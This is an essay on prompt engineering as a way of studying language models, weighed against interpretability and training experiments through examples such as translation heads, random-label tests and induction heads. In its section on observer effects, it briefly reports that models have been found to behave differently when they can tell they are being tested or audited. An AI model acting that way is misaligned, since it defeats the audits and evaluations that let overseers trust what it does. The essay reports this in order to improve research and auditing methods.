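# Prompt engineering as a research focus: what it achieves and what it leaves unexplained about models

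## Prompts, internals and training

Prompt engineering is the search for the prompt that gets the best results from a given language model on a given task, without changing the model. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, worked examples, earlier turns of a conversation and documents the user has pasted in. Someone who adds "answer in one sentence" to a question, reads the reply and tries other wording is doing prompt engineering by hand. Programs can also search through many candidate prompts.

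Context engineering, a newer term, is the work of deciding what to include in a language model's input. An application built on a model seldom passes on the user's question alone. At each step, its software assembles a new input from standing instructions, retrieved documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use and summaries of what happened earlier. People who also use the term "prompt engineering" usually reserve it for the wording of the instructions. From here on, "prompt" means all the text a model receives, so context engineering is prompt engineering on a larger scale.

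Prompting was a minor research topic in 2020. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, searched the abstracts of the main computational linguistics conferences for the word "prompt" and found 9 papers for that year, 236 for 2022 and 1,445 for 2025. Keyword matching is a crude measure, but it is unlikely to explain growth this large. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, trace the interest to a few discoveries. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 would produce a summary if "TL;DR" followed an article. In 2020, researchers found that its successor, GPT-3, could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning). In 2022, they found that models did better at mathematics when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps (chain of thought). ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Holtzman and Tan want to separate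 prompt engineering from what they call prompt science, which varies prompts to test claims about how models behave.

### From a prompt to a probability

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. A prompt in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) lists five English words with their French translations ("computer" with "ordinateur", "ant" with "fourmi"), then ends after the English word "cloud", where the French should come next. The paper studies Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has to produce the right answer, "nuage", in pieces, starting with the token "nu".

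The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. At every position, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and adds it to the existing vector. Each layer has many components called attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ideally, "nu" has most of the probability.

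Processing a prompt involves two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, about seven billion of them in Llama 2 7B, determine what each layer does with the vectors it receives, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are those vectors and the other intermediate results, which the model computes anew each time.

To write more than one token, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A whole answer *y*, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, therefore has a probability that depends on the prompt *x* and the weights *w*:

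p(y | x; w) = p(y₁ | x; w) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; w) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; w) × …

Prompt engineering changes the prompt *x*, leaves the weights *w* alone and looks for the highest average score on the task. Software often picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A claim about behaviour is therefore a claim about how often the behaviour occurs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) drew 30 responses to each prompt they studied and counted how many showed a given behaviour.

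### Where the weights come from

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's distribution with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Regularities that help with prediction, such as how French forms plurals, can end up in *w* without anyone having to write them in or know which ones are there.

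Most developers say little about the details of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, releasing the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion rich in code, mathematics and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The models then went through several kinds of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on chosen data. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days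 on 1,024 processors, including 47 days before fine-tuning began, and cost about $2.75 million. All these stages adjust the same *w*, so it is hard to tell afterwards which stage produced a given behaviour.

### Three places to intervene

A researcher can often get a model to translate an English sentence into French with a one-line instruction, such as "Translate from English to French", or with a few translated examples and no instruction.

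A researcher can instead leave out the request and alter the model's activations. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) did this in *Translation Heads* with several open models, including Google's Gemma 3. To find the attention heads that mattered, they compared prompts containing five good translation examples with corrupted versions of the same prompts. In some corrupted prompts, the example translations were in various wrong languages; in others, they were in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences. The team took each head's average activation from the good prompts, inserted it while the model processed a corrupted one, and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. A few heads had a clearly larger effect than the rest, and the ones that restored the correct language were mostly different from the ones that restored the meaning.

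They then gave the model a bare sentence between the letters "Q" and "A", without mentioning translation or any language, and added the average outputs of those heads to its activations as it wrote. When they used about 1% of the heads for each of the two jobs, the 12-billion-weight Gemma model translated about as well as it did when instructed. When they used only one of the two groups, it translated badly. When the model was given an ordinary instruction, silencing the same heads damaged translation far more than silencing random ones. Changing a model's behaviour through its activations in this way is called steering.

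A researcher can also change the weights. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by Google's translation research team, describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 on translated text and then applying reinforcement learning, with automatic measures of translation quality as the main rewards. Over 55 language pairs, the 12-billion-weight model's average error score fell from 4.86 to 3.60 on a scale where 25 is worst. The untuned model more than twice its size scored 4.04. The drop alone would be weak evidence, because a version of the same error measure was one of the rewards. But professional translators also preferred the tuned 27-billion-weight model to its untuned counterpart for most of the ten pairs they rated. The two models were about equal for German, and the tuned model was worse for Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names.

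Prompts, activations and weights are connected. A prompt can affect the output only through the activations, so Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting as a form of steering that is strong at some tokens and very weak at others. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that a change to a weight can also be rewritten as a change to the activations that follow. In practice, the three differ in what a researcher needs to use them.

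**Access.** Prompting needs only black-box access, meaning a way to send text and read the reply. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observed that this is usually all outsiders get for the most powerful models, and that remains true in late 2026. Some providers also return probabilities, though perhaps for only the top five tokens at each step, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). Steering requires access to the activations, so researchers usually have to run an open model on their own machines. Changing the weights usually requires access to them too, but fine-tuning on custom data can be an intermediate arrangement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box access, short of the full white-box view of a model's internals.

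**Cost.** Karvonen and colleagues estimate that one complete investigation of a behaviour, with 5 to 15 prompt experiments, costs $1 to $2 in fees. Steering requires no training, only hardware that can run the model and a set of prompts from which to compute the change. The cost of changing weights depends heavily on which stage of training the researcher repeats. A full preference-tuning run on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 takes about 40 processor-hours, according to *GAW-PO* (2026). Pretraining costs far more, an estimated $26,000 for a model of only four billion weights, according to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026).

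**Skill.** Anyone who can write can write a prompt, though not necessarily a good one. Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting as easy to use and fine-tuning as hard, because fine-tuning needs training infrastructure, data and a good deal of adjustment. They decline to rate steering, for which people still mostly write their own code and choose layers and strengths by trial and error. They also count prompting and steering as reversible and fine-tuning as irreversible. That seems too strong, because anyone who has kept a copy of the old weights can go back to them. The ratings, which Ostermann and colleagues call indicative, summarise earlier papers and involve no new tests.

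### Three answers to "why did the model do that?"

Llama 2 completes the list with "nuage". One researcher might explain this by the French words in the prompt, another by something that happens in the middle layers, and a third by the bilingual web pages in the training data. All three could be right, because they are answering different questions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods of explanation in a similar way, by whether they attribute a model's behavior to features of the input, components of the model or items of training data.

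An **input explanation** identifies the part of the prompt that the behaviour depended on. To test one, a researcher edits that part, keeps the rest of *x* and all of *w* the same, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. If replacing the French labels and examples with German ones makes the model write "Wolke", the language of the answer depended on them. The conclusion always depends on which edit was made, and a clumsy edit changes several things at once. It also covers only the kinds of prompt that researchers have tried. Karvonen and colleagues state that their own explanations are of this kind and do not concern the model's internal computation or its training data.

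An **internal explanation** identifies which activations and components produced the behaviour, and what they computed. Researchers test such an explanation by changing activations while the model runs, keeping the weights and the prompt fixed. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 two prompts, one for the Italian word for "book" and the other for the Chinese word for "lemon". They copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at an early layer, the most likely output was still the Chinese for "lemon". From layer 12 it was "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), and from about layer 16 it was "libro" (Italian for "book"). The model had apparently determined the output language a few layers before the concept. Editing the prompt could not have revealed that order, because it lets researchers observe only inputs and outputs.

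This sort of explanation is not easy even with access to a model's weights. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond the Black Box* that researchers still have to treat large models largely as black boxes, partly because of their size. Finding a component that affects an answer is also only a first step towards explaining what that component does.

A **training explanation** identifies the data or the stage of training that gave the model the computation. The direct test is to train again without the suspected cause. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) reported that the training text of Google's PaLM contained more than 30 million translation pairs that nobody had planned to include. These pairs were a plausible source of PaLM's ability to translate, but counting them could not show that the model needed them. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language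 Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran the direct test on small models with 1.35 billion weights each. When they removed every document containing two languages, about 2% of the text, the average score on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. The score was 20.2 when they restored only the documents that contained translations, and 12.4 when they restored only those that mixed languages without translating.

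That is about as clear as training explanations get, and it required twelve models at roughly 6,144 processor-hours each. At the $1.50 an hour that *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* assumes for such processors, the total cost is about $110,000, for models far smaller than the ones most people use. Retraining once for each document is impractical, so many methods estimate the effect of removing data instead. Outsiders often cannot make even these estimates because most open models are only open-weight, which means the developer releases the final *w* but keeps the training data private.

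Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Shao and colleagues found by retraining that translated documents matter, but they had to analyse the models' representations separately to learn what had changed inside the models. That analysis showed that removing the bilingual text mainly disrupted the matching of individual words across languages, while the matching of whole sentences largely survived. Lasnier and colleagues found the heads but did not show which documents had formed them. The two teams studied different models, so combining their findings means assuming that the models are alike. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) followed the internals through training by examining 26 versions of one model, EuroLLM, saved during pretraining. Representations of concepts that several languages share appeared early, and translation was more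 accurate for languages with a larger share of the training text. The second result is a correlation, since nobody retrained EuroLLM with different shares.

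## Why critics call prompt research shallow, and how its defenders answer

A prompt experiment yields only an input explanation, and researchers disagree about whether that amounts to understanding the model. The case against has four premises:

1. To understand a model is to know why it behaves as it does and to predict what it will do in new conditions.
2. Prompt findings are input-output regularities. When this text goes in, that behaviour becomes more or less frequent.
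3. These regularities hold for one model and one wording, and often fail for others.
4. Accounts of a model's internals or of its training go deeper and stay true for longer.

The charge of shallowness depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. A regularity that held for every large model and every sensible wording would predict a great deal, even if nobody could explain it. Astronomers used Kepler's laws to predict the positions of planets for decades before Newton explained why the laws held.

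### Who holds which premise

The four-premise argument is a reconstruction. The researchers who come closest to it each assert a part, usually while discussing something else.

In the opinion article *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Meredith Ringel Morris, who works on AI and human-computer interaction, argues that prompting is a poor interface that developers should phase out, because prompts only look like natural language. Much of the article concerns ordinary users. People in conversation ask for clarification and pick up on tone. Changes in a prompt's spelling or punctuation that a person would ignore can alter the output a good deal, and some successful prompts for image generators hardly resemble English.

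The rest of the article is about research and supports a version of premise 3. Morris fears that "prompt-hacking" will cause a replication crisis like psychology's. Prompt-hacking means trying dozens or hundreds of prompts and reporting the one that worked, without checking whether the result survives a small rewording, another model or a second run. Morris does not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Morris proposes replication, fuller reporting that includes discarded prompts, and perhaps registering prompts in advance. These remedies would be pointless if no prompt finding could pass the checks, so Morris's claim is weaker than premise 3. The article never recommends studying models' internals instead.

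Writing in Communications of the ACM (2022), Subbarao Kambhampati thought that large models were starting to look like alien organisms and that AI research was turning into a natural science, "even if an ersatz one". Researchers had recently found that GPT-3 reasoned better after "seemingly magical incantations", above all "Let's think step by step". In Kambhampati's account, researchers observe what a model seems able to do, remove a component here and there, and form a qualitative sense of what improves performance. Engineers, by contrast, design a system for a purpose and don't celebrate when it turns out to have unrelated abilities. Still, Kambhampati is more ambivalent than hostile. The article compares the new field with biology and medicine, which also manage without proofs, and raises the question of how to deploy systems that come with no guarantees.

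Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who trains small models on artificial data, has an aim close to premises 3 and 4. The abstract of *Physics of Language Models*, a 2024 ICML conference tutorial, promises "universal laws of all LLMs, not just a specific version like GPT/Llama". The method is to control the training data and then probe the inner workings of the resulting models. The abstract contrasts this method with benchmarking but does not mention prompt experiments.

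Research on auditing AI systems makes the clearest case that studying a model's internals yields deeper findings than prompting alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) compares auditors who have only black-box access with auditors who can also inspect weights and activations, or read documents about the training data and methods. The extra access allows stronger attacks on the model, more thorough interpretation and more targeted tests. The paper does not claim that findings about internals last longer. According to *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026), prompts also cannot correct for biased or incomplete training data.

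Holtzman and Tan, the main defenders of prompt research, write that researchers dismiss prompting as a hack, as alchemy and as "dark magic", but they quote nobody who says so. The critics they do name, including Morris, are less harsh and mostly worry that prompting is unreliable. Morris mainly wants interfaces that are closer to human conversation, with menus and templates for some users, but Holtzman and Tan wrongly cite Morris for the view that models should work like traditional computer programs.

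### Prompt engineering and prompt science

Holtzman and Tan's paper exists as a preprint and in a somewhat different version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The preprint begins its defence by distinguishing prompt engineering from prompt science. Prompt engineering is often a brute-force search that makes no claim about why the best prompt works. Prompt science uses a model's inputs "to discover and confirm regularities" in its outputs. This work can be exploratory, where researchers try new prompts to see what happens, or confirmatory, where they vary prompts systematically to test a hypothesis. Holtzman and Tan insist that the claims must be falsifiable, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

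This definition accepts premise 2 outright. Let *e* be an edit to a prompt, such as adding that sentence, and let *B* be the behaviour of interest. With the weights *w* fixed, a prompt experiment estimates

effect of *e* = p(B | e(x); w) − p(B | x; w)

A prompt engineer looks for the edit that works best with one *w* and a narrow set of prompts *x*, while a prompt scientist should also want to know how far the effect extends to other prompts and models. In these terms, premise 3 is that the effect varies so much with *x* and *w* that an estimate for one combination is a poor guide to the rest. This could be true of only some edits, and researchers can find out which by running more prompts.

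The split achieves less than Holtzman and Tan want. A study of one wording on one model can make a falsifiable claim, and so count as prompt science, yet still be open to all of Morris's criticisms.

Defenders have a separate answer to the worry that prompt findings don't transfer between models. They say that in-context learning, chain of thought and retrieval-augmented generation (adding retrieved documents to the prompt) have all worked across families of large models, and that testing on several models is a good way to tell a general capability from a quirk. They are right about testing, but the success of these three methods is weak evidence about prompt findings in general, because the methods became famous by working on many models.

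The defenders' reply to prompt-hacking also misses part of Morris's point. They argue that a model gives no answers without a prompt, so the two should be evaluated together, and a better score from a better prompt reflects a real capability of that combination. That may be so, but readers still need to know how many prompts the researchers tried.

### Marr's levels

Holtzman and Tan's central claim is that prompting is behavioural science. Nobody designed a language model's abilities one by one, so they propose treating the model as a new kind of organism, "trained rather than programmed". In their analogy, people who met an intelligent alien species could learn things by playing simple card games with it that dissection would not easily show. Holtzman had made a similar argument in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023), written with West and Zettlemoyer. They wrote that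 the field had moved from stacking building blocks to looking for emergent behaviours, and that benchmarks were multiplying while explanations of behaviour were missing. Kambhampati had less enthusiastically described much the same situation a year earlier.

Holtzman and Tan relate prompting to interpretability using three levels of analysis from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how the system is physically realised.

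Addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, is a convenient example, because interpretability researchers have worked out how small networks do it. At the computational level, the network returns the remainder when a + b is divided by n, the number of hours on the clock. At the algorithmic level, Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that their network converted the numbers to angles. In simplified form, a becomes α = 2πa/n and b becomes β = 2πb/n, and the network combines them using identities such as

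cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This turns addition into rotation around a circle. The implementation is the specific weights and activations that hold and multiply the sines and cosines.

Holtzman and Tan say that prompting works best at the computational level and interpretability at the implementation level, and that the two meet at the algorithmic level. They use the clock result to illustrate the implementation level. But the rotation in that result is a procedure, so the example seems to belong at the algorithmic level. If so, interpretability covers more of their scheme than they suggest.

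Later work found that other networks do the same sums by a different procedure. Someone who saw only correct answers could not tell the two kinds of network apart. But a 12-hour clock allows only 144 sums, so an observer could check them all and list the answers in a table. Examining the network's internals would then explain how it adds without predicting anything the table lacks, although Premise 1 treats explanation and prediction as the same thing. No complete table is possible for a chatbot, so knowing its procedure could also help to predict answers that nobody has checked.

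Holtzman and Tan illustrate the computational level with a study of ciphers by Tom McCoy and colleagues. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with other shifts. Holtzman and Tan take this as a hint that the model has the ability because its training text contained many examples of those shifts.

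The cipher study is a good example of what prompt research can achieve. Its finding covers more than one prompt and suggests a prediction, that the model will also do badly on rare variants of other common tasks. But the proposed explanation concerns the model's training, and prompts alone cannot confirm it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the study has to use frequency on the internet as a proxy for frequency in that data. The three shifts, 1, 3 and 13, are also unusual in other ways, because 1 and 3 are small and shifting by 13 twice restores the original text. A direct test would be to train several models on text with different amounts of each cipher, much as Shao and colleagues did with translated documents.

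Holtzman and Tan also see an advantage in describing models in words, because a phrase like "think step by step" can express a hypothesis that researchers cannot yet make precise. In the conference version, they concede a danger: "We can easily fool ourselves into thinking we understand more than we do", by assuming that a word means to the model what it means to us. They also name cases there where interpretability is clearly the better tool. For instance, prompting is useless on a model that is too weak at language to respond sensibly, and poorly suited to studying how a model handles pieces of text smaller than a token.

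### The comparison with psychology and neuroscience

Holtzman and Tan compare prompting with behavioural psychology and interpretability with cognitive neuroscience, and say that understanding people takes both fields. They cite *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, a 2017 paper in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording concluded that a neuroscientist could not. Engineers know exactly how a microprocessor works, so the failure to understand one was a warning about the neuroscientists' methods.

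*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) takes the comparison further, with examples from a 2017 article by John Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would conclude that flight exists. Another example is weakly electric fish, which locate objects by the distortions in their own electric fields. When two of them meet, they adjust their signals to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals across the whole fish. After observing how the fish catch prey, they realised that such broad signals mostly correspond to communication, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

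The fish example is a strong argument for studying behaviour early, but not for stopping there, because watching the fish hunt led to a better experiment on the mechanism. Friedman and Duede also do not want to abandon interpretability, though they doubt it will provide the largest part of the explanation.

They also describe work that never looks inside a model. In a 2025 study, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated views had shifted significantly and their choices had shifted with them. Anyone deciding how long to leave an AI assistant running on one task could use that result without knowing the mechanism.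 Friedman and Duede admit that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they welcome the caution this imposes. Still, this is a large concession, because premise 1 requires prediction in new conditions.

Holtzman and Tan think models are in one respect easier to study than people. They write in their preprint that models "do not suffer from observer effects", can be made almost deterministic, and allow many experiments on the same subject in parallel. That sentence is not in the conference version. The claim is partly right. Asking a model a question doesn't change its weights, so the next trial can start from exactly the same state, which no psychologist can arrange with a human subject. But "observer effects" usually also covers subjects who behave differently because they know someone is watching, and later experiments have found models that do this. Friedman and Duede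 treat such behaviour as something a behavioural study has to allow for.

The problem extends to auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. That remains a good argument. The paper also says that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this is not guaranteed if the model can tell an audit from ordinary use. Researchers cannot assume that the model behaves the same way in both cases, but they can look for a difference by comparing prompts that resemble tests with prompts that do not.

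### Mathematics, training and the list of discoveries

Holtzman and Tan answer two more complaints, that prompting lacks mathematics and that it involves no model training. They cite work on the research culture of machine learning for the second complaint but name no one who makes the first.

On mathematics, defenders reply that today's notation may not suit the most important facts about language models. They point out that plant breeders had systematic methods for getting the crops they wanted long before anyone understood genes, which shows that useful discoveries can come before equations. But the example also supports the critics, because breeders could produce better wheat without being able to explain how wheat inherits its traits. Gregor Mendel would have been a better example for the defence. He crossed peas, counted the offspring and inferred rules of inheritance that were both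 mathematical and explanatory, without ever seeing a gene. Prompt experiments can be quantitative too, since researchers can estimate and compare the probabilities of a model's outputs.

Defenders of prompt research reply that criticizing it for not training models confuses prestige with scientific value. This answers the snobbish form of the complaint, but a stronger form is that some explanations are about training and can't be tested properly without changing it.

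Behind both replies stands a list of discoveries. Holtzman and Tan claim that "virtually every major capability breakthrough originated from careful prompting experiments", while interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". The items on the list differ a good deal in what they owe to prompting:

- **In-context learning.** Prompting revealed this ability in GPT-3, but not how the model does it or what in its training made it possible.
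- **Chain of thought.** Prompting showed that written-out steps improve scores. Holtzman and Tan suggest that models exploit a link in their training text between careful reasoning and correct answers. They also mention later evidence that models can benefit from extra computation without reasoning in words. The original result does not decide between the two.
- **Constitutional AI.** In this method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then fine-tune it on the revisions. Prompts produce the data, but the lasting change comes from training. The conference version's remark that the method "doesn't modify the model's internals" is wrong, because fine-tuning changes the weights.
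- **The reversal curse.** Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Lukas Berglund and colleagues established this in 2023 partly by fine-tuning models on invented facts in one order and asking about them in the other, so it is as much a training result as a prompting one.

The list is good evidence that prompting leads to discoveries, but much weaker evidence that it explains them. Advocates chose the examples, and there is no matching count of discoveries that came from studying a model's internals. That count would include the clock networks, whose rotations nobody discovered by prompting. If prompting did produce most of the early discoveries, one reason may be that it costs little and almost anyone can do it.

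Discovering new phenomena is still valuable in a young field. The blog post *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025) complains that plain observations of AI systems are hard to publish unless they improve performance or tell a compelling story, which means that the phenomenon must either appear in many settings or be very surprising. The post argues that this standard is too high for the current stage of the science. Premise 3 sets a similar standard, which is reasonable for an explanation but harsh for a first report.

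### What would count for or against premises 3 and 4

Testing premise 3 requires no access to a model's internals. Researchers could take a published prompt effect, reword the prompt in many ways that keep its meaning, and measure the effect of every version on several models that the original study did not use. Unpredictable changes in the effect's direction or size would support the premise for that effect, while a stable effect, or changes the researchers had predicted, would count against it. Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Repeating the original prompt on the original model is not a severe test of a general claim.

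Premise 4 is that accounts of internals or training both go deeper and last longer, but a deeper account can be shorter-lived. An account of particular attention heads in Llama 2 may go deep, but it concerns one set of weights. When the developer trains a successor, researchers have to find the heads again, if the new model has them at all. A behavioural rule such as "examples in the prompt help" may well outlast the account of the heads.

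Findings about a model's internals can also depend on wording. Several teams have trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Friedman and Duede recount that an early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later researchers found a more general pattern in the activations, and a second one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. The early probe therefore had the fault that premise 3 attributes to prompts, and later work partly fixed it.

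Findings from controlled training have held up better. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights to check predictions from artificial-data experiments on models with fewer than 100 million. As predicted, adding small connections between neighbouring tokens improved the standard Transformer design at every size, and the largest models needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on a knowledge benchmark. The predictions largely held across an eightyfold increase in size, which supports premise 4. However, they concern model design and do not explain why a finished chatbot gave a particular answer. Checking them was also expensive, at roughly $100,000 for each of the largest runs.

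Some of the most informative measurements in that study came from very simple prompts. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year without letting them reason in writing. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, and adding 500 unrelated tokens to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Standard benchmark scores had not revealed this weakness. The training runs and the prompts were parts of one experiment, so it is hard to rank one above the other.

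A forecasting contest could test premise 4 directly. One team would get only a model's responses to a set of prompts, and another would also get the model's activations or training data. With the same budget, both would predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt, then do the same for its successor. Premise 4 implies that the second team should win both rounds. Researchers have begun to study parts of this. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Jing Huang and colleagues whose title reports that internal mechanisms "robustly predict" behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Such predictions would support the whole premise only if they also beat those of a well-funded team using only prompts, and continued to do so for the next model.

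## Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a good case for comparing the three kinds of explanation, because researchers have tried all of them on it. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), made it widely known. The team put a few solved examples of a task, such as short sums or English phrases with French translations, before a new case. The model often completed the new case correctly, with no change to its weights. Results improved with more examples and with larger models.

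A prompt for judging film reviews might look like this:

```
Review: A warm and very funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
Review: The whole cast is superb. Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot makes no sense at all. Sentiment:
```

A capable model continues with "negative". It may have learned from the examples which reviews go with which label, as a conventional classifier learns from its training set. Or it may already have been able to judge reviews, and the examples only show what sort of answer should come next. The second explanation is plausible because three reviews are very little to learn from, and the words "positive" and "negative" already have meanings.

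### Random labels and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving the examples random labels. They used six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Each model chose its answers in two ways. "Direct" scoring picks the label that is most probable given the input, and "channel" scoring picks the label that makes the input most probable.

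For nearly all the models, random labels lowered scores by 5 points or less. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so the examples kept most of their benefit. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, but by almost nothing with channel scoring. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the possible answers, the kind of text and the format. They wrote that if learning means picking up which input goes with which label, their findings suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

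That conclusion was too strong. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the experiment on newer open models and measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. Wherever the examples had helped at all, random labels almost always made the probabilities worse. On film reviews, random labels lowered the largest Llama 2 model's average log probability for the right label by 0.51, which corresponds to a probability about 40% lower. These changes often did not show up in accuracy. The earlier study had used 16 examples in most of its tests, and only one of its models had over 20 billion weights. Kossen and colleagues found that random labels do more harm in longer prompts.

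Kossen and colleagues then tested whether models could tell which of two co-authors on the paper had written a private message, a task that could not have been in the training data. Llama 2 models did clearly better than chance, so they must have learned something about the two writing styles from the prompt.

Flipped labels consistently contradict what the words mean, so a model can learn a pattern from them that random labels don't provide. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in six tasks, for example by labelling every positive example "negative" and every negative one "positive". The prompts had 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant that a model was following the examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models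 barely changed, and even the largest GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, are better evidence that scale matters. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Versions of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell below the level of guessing.

These results sound contradictory, but simple addition can reconcile them. Define a model's margin as the log probability of the label that the examples point to, minus that of the other label. Suppose it has two parts, *R* from the pairings in the examples and *P* from the meaning of the label words:

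- ordinary labels: margin = R + P
- flipped labels: margin = R − P
- random labels: R is about zero, so the true label still wins by P

Random labels therefore reduce the model's confidence without changing many answers, even if *R* is large when the labels are consistent. Flipped labels change the answer only once *R* exceeds *P*. (The sum is a simplification, because the examples also affect *P* by showing which labels are possible.)

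Prompts can be used to measure *R* but not to find out what produces it. The model might fit a rule to the examples, copy the labels of similar examples, or recognise a kind of task from its training, and all three could give the same answers.

### Induction heads

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position so far. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors.

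Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that a pair of such heads might be behind most in-context learning. Together the two heads follow the rule "A B … A, so predict B". Take the sequence A B C A:

| Position | Token | Added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" |
| 3 | C | "comes after B" |
| 4 | A | "comes after C" |

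The first head, in an early layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The second, the induction head, is in a later layer. At the final A, its query matches the key "comes after A" at position 2, so it copies B from there and makes B more probable as the next token. If the model writes B, the same two steps lead from the new B to C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also works through this case. This process works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

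Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, where no head can build on another's output, showed neither change. To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, a step that otherwise requires an earlier head. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team did not run this removal test on its largest models, where the evidence was mostly correlational.

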